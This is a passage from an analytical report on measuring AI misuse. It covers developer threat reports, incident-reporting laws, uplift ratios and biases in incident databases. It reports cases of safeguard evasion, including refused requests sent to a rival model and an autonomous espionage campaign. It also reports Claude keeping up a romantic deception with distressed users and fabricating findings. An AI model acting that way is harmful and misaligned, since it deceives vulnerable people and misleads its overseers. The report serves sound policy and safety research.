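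The companies also rely on different evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI work mainly from their own logs. Google's May 2026 edition lists as sources its Gemini models, its own research and the work of Mandiant, a subsidiary that companies call in after a break-in. Microsoft sometimes infers AI use from the code that attackers leave behind. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* mentions emoji in the code as one sign of AI use. *AI Hacking Incidents* would grade such a case as "strong".

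The reports also count different things. Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from state-backed actors in July 2025, according to a figure from its 2025 annual report cited in California Insider's *Microsoft*. One influence operation could account for dozens of these. OpenAI has also changed its format. In February 2026 it published a collection of case studies, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), but four of its reports between June and October covered only six operations in total. Anyone who counted OpenAI's reports would see a surge caused by the publishing schedule.

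### Three cases from September 2026

A China-based app studio used Claude to write messages for invented personas on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Users bought in-app coins to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 users. They accounted for about 2.36 million messages. Roughly a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and do other things Claude couldn't.

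In almost all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character, even with some users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A reporter might have found one of those users, but could hardly have discovered that the same operator ran 20 apps or that no single conversation revealed the scheme. However, a reporter would first have asked how much the users lost, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

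In the second case, a group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and two types of missile. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into use.

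Outside investigators usually reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware, so a failed test might leave them nothing to examine. Anthropic could date the failure to within hours but had only a limited view of the rest of the programme. It also found that the group had built simulation tools that work offline without Claude, so any later progress may not appear in Anthropic's logs.

In the third case, the chikungunya grant application proposed to look for mutations that make the virus spread more easily or evade the immune system, then engineer them into live virus. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, though the work was to take place at a military institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to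 turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic describes the people in all five of its biological cases as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. So none of the five clearly counts as misuse, even though they appear in a report on misuse. In the two cases about venoms and toxins, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from regions where it isn't available. That breaks its rules whatever the purpose, so these two bans don't show that the work was misuse. Anthropic withholds the names of the scientists' institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could put them in danger.

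For the chikungunya case, an analyst could code the breach of the regional rules as confirmed, the intent as unknown and the harm as none recorded. Leaving such cases out would hide some of the most worrying activity in the report, but counting them as malicious uses would go further than Anthropic itself does.

### What the logs add and what they miss

Failed misuse attempts are perhaps the most useful part of a developer's records, because the AIID normally excludes cases where a built-in safeguard works. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that asked ChatGPT for comments insulting a Chinese dissident. The model refused to write personal attacks on him. Google's February 2026 edition describes a China-based hacking group that used Gemini several days a week and failed to get it to create tools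 that broke Google's rules. These are single examples, so they don't show how often models refuse.

A sequence of requests can also connect AI use to a later attack. One hacking group asked Gemini for the email addresses of particular people. Soon afterwards, Google saw the group send fraudulent emails to all of those addresses, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is good evidence that the AI use was part of the attack, although the group might have found the addresses without it. The link was weaker in another case, where a group used Gemini to research people in Pakistan and later attacked similar targets there, but Google did not see it attack the people it had researched.

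Logs record what users typed, which can be false. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October report used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors about their successes. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they also asked it to find events they could take credit for without having been involved. OpenAI found outside evidence for some of their claims but could not corroborate all of them. For example, the operators said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and a Peruvian news outlet had reported on one event, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish member of the European Parliament then responded to the story.

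The largest gap is activity on other services. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to edit images and suggest replies for its paid workers. The chikungunya platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so the answers are in the competitor's logs rather than Anthropic's, which contain only the refusals. Some of the platform's traffic also went through a service that keeps no record of content. Anthropic shared its findings with other companies in both cases, but the published account still mainly describes what happened on Claude.

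For the same reason, a developer record can make AI look more central to an operation than it was. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) handles this well by describing AI and non-AI activity under separate headings. The campaign promoted a supposed research institute and used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but the articles on the institute's website came from elsewhere. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found 34 were copies of work published by others.

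The model named in an incident record may not be the one the user chose. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic thinks the customer was probably linked to the Chinese military. The customer believed they were using Moonshot's model, so the case is not evidence that they preferred Claude.

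Developers seldom learn what happened to the victims. They have better information on influence operations, because the posts are public and researchers have a scale for how far they spread. OpenAI put the two campaigns in its June report in the lowest category, with little or no visible engagement. It put the Russian operation of October in category five, the second highest, after politicians in several countries commented on its claims. These reports have no comparable scale for fraud or espionage.

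### What companies must report by law

Laws that require companies to report incidents should in principle prevent them from choosing which cases to disclose. The four most important provisions are two in the European Union's AI Act, one in California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and one in New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect on 1 January 2027).

| Provision | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives reports | What becomes public |
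|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authorities | No duty to publish reports |
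| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Annual reports by a new state office |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if a company used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. SB 53 applies above 10^26. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which are defined by their purpose instead. They include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, but would not normally include a fraudster's voice-cloning tool. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on other rules for high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed delaying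 in November 2025.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The fundamental rights category could cover the most misuse. Anthropic describes a hacker who used Claude to copy about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform. If those people were in the EU, the theft might qualify, although it is not obvious that a user's crime counts as an incident of the AI system.

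California's threshold is much higher. Its law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the one most relevant to misuse is harm from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also counts only certain kinds of contribution by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Based on the published facts, none of the three September cases comes close to this threshold. The dating apps involved fraud on a smaller scale, the rocket test is not known to have hurt anyone, and the grant application was only a plan.

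Few people can read the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, though officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. EU authorities must protect confidential information they receive under the AI Act. No regulator appears to have published incident data under any of these laws yet. California's first summary is due from January 2027, but it will give anonymised totals, so readers will probably be unable to match an incident to a news story or a company's threat report. If the summary lists no incidents, developers will have reported nothing above a very high threshold, but there could still have been a great deal of misuse.

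### The commercial-interest objection

For now, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose, and critics object that these accounts are impossible to check and good for business. After Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in November 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused it of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would help others look for the same attackers on their own networks.

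The objection has some force. If a company reports that one person with its model did work that used to take a skilled team, it is also telling customers how good the model is. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings together with a Google product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. OpenAI's June report is about covert campaigns against data centres and OpenAI itself, and the company had an obvious interest in how Americans saw both. The seventh harm area in Anthropic's report, distillation, mainly concerns rivals that copy Anthropic's models. The report also states that none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, except in one distillation case.

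The companies reply that they have a duty to disclose and that the reports help others protect themselves. Anthropic hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own services and governments will see new threats more clearly. It also says that, as far as it knows, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. If companies kept quiet to avoid being accused of advertising, the public would know even less.

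Much of what AI developers publish also does little to promote their products. Google wrote in February that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operations gain breakthrough capabilities from AI. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaigns against data centres and OpenAI itself had spread much beyond their own accounts, and acknowledged that the campaigns exploited existing public concerns. Anthropic can't have been trying to sell Claude when it admitted that Claude kept up a romantic deception with people in distress. Such statements deserve more trust than claims that flatter the company, though a company may also admit small failures to make the rest of its account more believable.

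Outsiders can check some details. Anthropic's latest report includes internet addresses and domains for several cases, which answers part of the complaint from 2025. Two months before the report, Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian espionage group's methods. But such confirmation mostly establishes that an attack took place. Anyone can look up the dating apps' domains, but confirming that Claude wrote the messages requires access to the logs. The European Commission has the power to request information from providers of general-purpose models, so it could check such a case, but it might not be free to publish its findings.

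## Estimating how much AI added in a case

A developer's logs can show in detail what someone did with a model, but uplift also depends on what that person would have done without it, which the logs don't record.

### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is how well a person does a harmful task with AI, and H is how well they do it with conventional tools such as a search engine. An HAI/H ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means the person did five times as well with AI. The units cancel, so analysts can compare a fraud measured in dollars with a hacking campaign measured in victims.

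If the person could not have done the task without AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning flag that calls for the closest scrutiny. In practice, zero is hard to tell from a small number. If one novice in a thousand can do a task unaided, probably none of the 50 unaided novices in a study will succeed, and a single success in the group with AI will then produce an infinite ratio.

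An incident shows at most the numerator, what was achieved with AI, and often only part of it. In the dating-app case, Anthropic could count the messages but not the money that users lost. The estimate can also depend heavily on what is measured. AI might have multiplied the studio's messages by a hundred but only doubled its income, if most of the people who paid would also have paid to chat with a human impostor.

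### Four ways to supply the baseline

The most direct method is to compare what the same actor achieved with and without AI. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who set up a DeepSeek model to find and attack targets on its own, and also attacked some by hand. The confirmed impact came from the manual attacks. This comparison holds the hacker's skill constant, but it doesn't prove that the model added nothing, because he may have kept the most promising targets for himself.

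Comparisons over time have a different weakness, because people improve with practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plans with one on the second. Nobody revised a plan without a model, so any improvement could be partly due to the extra day. Similarly, if a criminal adopts AI in his second year of crime, any improvement may be partly due to experience.

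An analyst can instead look at similar actors who don't use AI, but it is hard to decide who is similar. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) points out that state hackers had the upper hand long before AI, so their baseline is much higher than a lone activist's. In 2026, Anthropic found that one French-speaking activist had used Claude to get inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations. Anthropic compares such campaigns with the teams of skilled operators they would previously have required. That is a reasonable way to estimate the labour saved, but a comparison with other lone activists would better show how much extra harm this person could do. It would also have to allow for the possibility that the activists who adopt AI are the more capable ones.

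Expert estimates are easy to get and often the only option. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices that provides one test of their accuracy. Forecasters had predicted that 12% of the novices would complete the main tasks without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a ratio of 0.79. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the error. Some errors went the other way. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, but it turned out to be much easier than they thought.

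Controlled trials provide the best baseline because random assignment makes the groups with and without AI comparable. But they measure uplift for volunteers rather than criminals, and on safe substitutes for the harmful task. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on the substitute. An analyst who applies a trial's ratio to an incident is using results from different people and usually an older model.

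### A worked example

Suppose a criminal group used AI to break into a company and copy its customer data in one week. Investigators ask several security specialists how long the same group would have needed without AI, and the answers range from two to ten weeks. For a task measured in time, faster is better, so U is the unaided time divided by the aided time. Here, U lies between 2 and 10.

The result is best reported as a range of 2 to 10. The arithmetic midpoint is 6, but the geometric mean, which is usually more suitable for ratios, is about 4.5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials around the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give 5 as an example. Because 5 falls within the range, we can't tell whether this case passed that threshold.

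The aided time may be uncertain too. If the group spent a week planning before it opened the account that investigators can see, the aided time was two weeks and U lies between 1 and 5. If nobody knows whether the group did this planning, U lies between 1 and 10, and it is no longer certain that AI gave any uplift.

The calculation also assumes that the group would have persisted. If it would have given up after three weeks, and the specialists who estimated ten weeks are right, the theft would not have happened without AI. A tenfold gain in speed would mean ten times the harm only if the group spent the nine weeks it saved on nine more victims of similar value.

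### Speed, scale and depth

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Depth seems to cover both how far an actor gets into a victim's systems and how much specialist knowledge they can apply. Separating speed, scale and depth is useful because AI can change one without changing the others. The table pairs three of the report's cases with the comparison each would need.

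| Dimension | What the case shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Extortionists went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | How long the same people took before they used AI |
| Scale | A criminal actor attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days | How many it could attack in four days with older tools |
| Depth | A Chinese-speaking group produced more than a dozen possible findings of unknown flaws in network equipment in a month | How many it found by hand, and how many of the findings were real |

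All three figures lack a baseline. They are impressive, and a security specialist might reasonably infer from them that AI helped a great deal, but that inference depends on the specialist's own idea of the normal pace.

Anthropic also ranks operations by autonomy, from people who asked Claude for help with code to systems that ran for hours or days with almost no human input. It warns that autonomy and harm are separate, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic believes autonomy makes attacks cheaper but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. If so, AI would probably increase the number of attacks more than the damage each one does, and a study of single cases would tend to miss that.

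### What the ARiES score measures

Anthropic also scores people who misuse Claude for hacking, using the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. The score has three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm they requested, and the observed or potential impact. Anthropic calculates these using threat intelligence and its safety classifiers. The total, from 0 to 100, places the actor in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

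Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any one of them should fail. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, because they want to identify cases that deserve attention, and multiplying by zero would hide some of those. Their examples include an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a dangerous, self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding tool, and a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim. Multiplication would give both cases a score of zero, the first for lack of intent and the second for lack of impact, though Anthropic would want to catch both. Guru and colleagues accept that their score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

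One case can be more concerning than another even if AI provided less uplift. Suppose a simplified concern score adds up ratings from 0 to 10 for the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the impact. A state hacking group that breaks into a ministry and uses AI only to translate a few emails might get 10, 1 and 10, a total of 21. A beginner who gets his first working malware from a chatbot but hasn't used it might get 2, 9 and 3, a total of 14. The beginner almost certainly gained more from AI, but a security team would be right to deal with the state group first.

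The component for the model's contribution comes closest to measuring uplift, but it doesn't compare that contribution with what the user could have done without the model. For example, a model can write an entire program that the user could have downloaded for free. Guru and colleagues sometimes blur the distinction between their scores and uplift. They conclude that the actors who get "the most uplift" are those who use Claude for hands-on work inside a victim's network, but their data show only that these actors score highest for concern.

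### The 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues applied the score to the 832 banned accounts that the OECD's monitor lists as a single incident. The accounts span one year. The researchers chose those with enough detail to analyse, so the sample leaves out many others that Anthropic banned. For each account, they wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the techniques it described, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that hackers use. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

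Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 accounts (67%) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring method may explain part of that gap, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities they weight most heavily.

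The 6.5% also isn't evidence that AI is of little use for lateral movement. Some of the other account holders may never have got into a network, and others may have used ordinary tools once inside.

The study claims that an attacker's skill is no longer a good indicator of how dangerous they are. Technical sophistication had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that skill and the number of techniques can each account for only about 8% of the variation in scores. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

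Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that AI now does the technical work for people who lack the skill. They may well be right, but we can't tell from a sample in which everyone used AI. The correlation might have been just as weak among hackers ten years ago, and they give no figure for a group without AI. The way accounts were selected could also have weakened the correlation, since an unskilled user who did little of interest would probably not have left enough detail to be included. The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1% between the two halves of the year, but for the same reason, this is a rise in concern and not in measured uplift.

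### The November 2025 espionage case

The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. Yet it used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the group's use of Claude Code to link techniques into whole attacks, a behavior for which ATT&CK has no category.

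The best-known figure from the case is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In its full report, Anthropic applies this figure to "tactical" work, estimates the human share of total effort at 10 to 20%, and bases its assessment on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Other accounts apply the figure more broadly. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* applies the figure to "multi-stage intrusions", and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) applies it to the "intrusion lifecycle". A campaign includes choosing the targets and building the system that directed Claude, and people did much of that.

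The share of work attributed to AI also depends on how the work is measured. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share was between about 1% and 14%. Measured by major decisions, it was far larger, because people picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated in its announcement that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

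Even knowing AI's exact share of the work would not give the uplift. Suppose people did 10 units of work and AI did 90. AI multiplied the group's labour by ten only if people would otherwise have had to do all 90 units by hand. If 60 of those units were wasted or were work that ordinary hacking software could have done, the group would have had to do 10 + 30 = 40 units without AI, so U is 40 / 10 = 4. If that was true of all 90, U is 1.

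Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The group also relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools for testing security, many of which already automate part of the job. But Claude also researched weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which a simple scanner doesn't do. Anthropic says a human team would have needed "vast amounts of time" for the same work but doesn't estimate how much.

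Outside researchers disputed how new this was. SecureWorld quotes the security specialist Michal Wozniak, who called it "fancy automation, nothing else". CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* cites experts who argued that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people, and who suggested that the group may have wanted to show what was possible. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also cites experts who questioned how autonomous the operation was. These objections mostly concern how much of the work AI did, which would not establish how much the attackers could have done without it.

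The campaign's results would be a better measure of uplift than the work AI did, but there is little data on them. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins among roughly 30 targets. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, which overstates the confirmed number several times over. Calculating an uplift ratio would also require knowing how many of the same targets the group could have breached with the same staff and no AI. A well-funded state group might have breached most of them, given more time. The case is good evidence that AI can carry out large parts of a real attack, but it doesn't show a fivefold or tenfold uplift.

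### Evidence from controlled trials

Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory to find out whether beginners could turn a model's answers to virology questions into working experiments. Nobody knew this at the time, although an OpenAI model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

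From June to August 2025, the 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked without human help on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks.

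Four people with AI did so, and five without. The ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI hindering success or more than doubling it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which makes "no significant difference" a poor summary. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing whether the data rule out an effect as large as a level of concern that researchers set in advance. The result is more informative on that test, because the whole interval lies well below their example threshold of 5.

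Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were each reached by a larger share of the AI group. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that bad advice from the models held beginners back, in addition to the usual explanation that they lacked hands-on skill no chatbot can teach. The paper examines transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one task, assembling pieces of DNA. Of the 56 people in the AI group who had appeared to choose the right materials, only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded,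 which makes the success rate 41% rather than the 21% suggested by the original data. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

AI already has a large effect on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues want every trial to include an AI-only condition, to show whether the person adds anything. Similarly, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reported that autonomous agents finished second in a live hacking contest, ahead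 of most human teams. A trial in which beginners do the prompting may therefore underestimate how much a model can help someone who lets it work by itself.

The Amazon study shows how much a finding of uplift depends on the rule for counting it. Gupta and colleagues counted a gain only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the measurement scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch with a model and when they revised an existing plan. In all four areas, experts rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level, but only radiological attacks met the rule. In at least one area, the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met the rule in a second round of tests. The 10% requirement is strict where success is rare. If a model raised a plan's chance of success from 1% to 6%,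 U would be 6, but the rise of five percentage points would not count.

Some trials now use another AI model as the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam, which had not yet been released, or Moonshot's Kimi K3. This comparison helps in deciding whether to release Beam, because people who are refused one model can turn to another. But it measures only what Beam adds beyond Kimi K3, which could be nothing even if both models are dangerous. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no group without AI, so that conclusion would have to rest on the quality of the plans alone, and the report says that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier.

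### Why a null average can coexist with striking cases

An average can hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a crime and each has a 5% chance of success, so about 50 succeed. AI then raises the chances of ten of them to 50% and does nothing for the rest. The expected number of successes rises to 54.5 and U is 1.09, which no trial of ordinary size would distinguish from 1. A group of 77 would probably include at most one of the ten. But about five of the successes would come from the ten people AI helped, and a company looking for notable misuse is likely to publish those cases.

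Real offenders also differ from trial participants in ways that could raise uplift. They can choose tasks that AI is good at, keep trying for months, and switch to a better model when one comes out. Many of the striking cases involve software, where a model can do the work itself. The weakest trial results come from laboratory work, where it can only give advice.

Striking cases would occur even if AI helped nobody. In the biology trial, four people completed the core tasks with AI and five completed them without it. If the first four had been criminals, investigators would have found eight weeks of chatbot logs full of technical questions and step-by-step answers, and each case would have looked like clear proof of uplift. The other five would not have appeared in an AI incident database.

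## Which cases never reach the record

The researchers who ran the biology trial knew how many people took part, so they could count the failures as well as the successes. Nobody keeps a list of everyone who tries to misuse AI. An analyst sees only the cases that became public and that a database's editors found, and has to judge how many are missing and whether they differ from the recorded ones.

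### Four filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel through which cases reach a public database. Merging the overlapping stages leaves four filters. Someone has to notice the harm (detection) and realise that AI played a part in it (attribution). An account of the case then has to reach the public (recording), and the database's editors or software have to find and accept that account (capture).

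A case gets into the database only if it passes all four filters, so its chance of being recorded is the product of four probabilities. The table shows this calculation for two invented cases: a public scandal over a deepfake of a well-known politician, and a quiet fraud in which a caller uses a cloned voice to persuade a pensioner to send money.

| Filter | Deepfake scandal | Quiet fraud | Ratio |
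|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Attribution to AI | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Capture by the database | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Recording chance (product) | 0.58 | 0.02 | 29 |

Together, the filters make the scandal 29 times as likely as the fraud to end up in the database, though no single filter accounts for more than a factor of four. If 100 such scandals and 2,900 such frauds occurred in a year, the database would gain about 58 of each, and a reader might think the two were equally common.

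Each probability in the table applies only to cases that have passed the filters above it. The 0.4 is the chance that someone recognises the use of AI in a fraud that has already been noticed. Multiplying average probabilities for all frauds instead would give the wrong answer, because cases that pass one filter tend to be more likely to pass the others. A victim who saved a recording of the call, for instance, can more easily show that the voice was fake and also has a better story for a journalist.

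Better databases can improve only the last filter, which is whether editors find the published accounts. If editors found every published account of quiet frauds, the chance that such a fraud is recorded would rise from 0.02 to 0.10, and nine out of ten would still be missing.

These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence on the real ones. For capture, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into one set of 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, or 32%, and the rest came only from the OECD's monitor. So the two human-edited databases seem to miss most of what an automated news search finds. The true share may be somewhat higher than 32%, because the researchers set their software to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, which leaves some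 duplicates. Part of the gap probably comes from how people find stories. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most of the AIID's contributors come across articles during ordinary reading instead of searching for them.

The earlier filters probably remove far more cases. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud, about 4,400 of which mentioned AI. For the same year, Mengesha and colleagues found 21 incidents in the AIID that matched their definition of deepfake investment scams on US residents. These counts aren't directly comparable, because one AIID incident can be a campaign with thousands of victims, and some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading scheme. Even so, 21 entries are unlikely to give a fair picture of the fraud behind 4,400 complaints.

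Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud in the United States complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit that handles consumer complaints. At that rate, there would be about 21 victims for every complaint. The ratio is probably lower for fraud involving AI, because the complaints that mentioned AI involved average losses of more than $140,000, and people who lose that much have a strong reason to complain.

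### Which cases the filters favour

There are at least six reasons to think that the filters don't remove misuse cases at random. If they did, a database would have too few cases, but its proportions would be about right.

Most of the evidence comes from news reports, so language and geography affect which cases are recorded. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. Some AIID contributors use machine translation to find stories in other languages, but a voice-cloning fraud in a small town in Indonesia is still recorded only if a local journalist reports it and a contributor looks for the story. The geographic distribution of recorded incidents therefore partly reflects where news organisations operate, and a country with no entries may have plenty of misuse.

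Journalists also prefer what is new. The first theft by deepfake video call made news worldwide, but the hundredth may get a paragraph in a local paper or nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual cases attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger in the AIID, though it doesn't measure either. If so, the types of misuse that have become most common may also be the ones the database misses most.

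Shame keeps many victims quiet, especially after romance fraud or sexual extortion. For harms too private to report or too common to make news, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys. Their example is sexual deepfakes made without consent, which they consider common enough for this to work. An anonymous survey avoids the last two filters because it doesn't depend on a journalist or an editor. The first two still apply, since people can't report a cloned voice if they still believe they were talking to their grandson.

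Organisations also have reasons to keep incidents secret. Governments may suppress terrorism cases for national security reasons, and companies have little to gain from announcing that they were attacked. The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual report on data breaches, based on cases from investigators, insurers and police forces. Mengesha and colleagues note that in the latest edition, about 96% of the recorded security incidents at large financial firms were confirmed breaches, compared with 34% for the financial sector as a whole. Large firms probably deal with failed attacks internally and call in outsiders only when data has been lost. This is more plausible than that they are so much worse at stopping attackers. An attack success rate calculated from such a record would be far too high.

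Financial filings also leave out most incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%) in those filings. Companies have to disclose only what would matter to an investor, so the omissions aren't necessarily concealment. When criminals run deepfake advertisements on a social network, for example, the victims bear most of the loss. In 42% of incidents involving fraud or similar manipulation, the company had never disclosed that type of AI risk, before or after the event.

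Careless offenders are easier to catch and therefore easier to study. Someone who tells a chatbot what they are planning, or leaves AI-written comments in malicious code, gives investigators something to find. A more careful person might commit the same crime and be recorded as an ordinary hacker, or never be noticed. So even if most offenders in a database are clumsy amateurs, that is weak evidence that most people who misuse AI are. Security companies create some bias in the other direction, because they watch state hacking groups closely and like to write about them. Competent offenders who are not important enough for anyone to track may be the most likely to be missing.

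### Misuse of open-weight models

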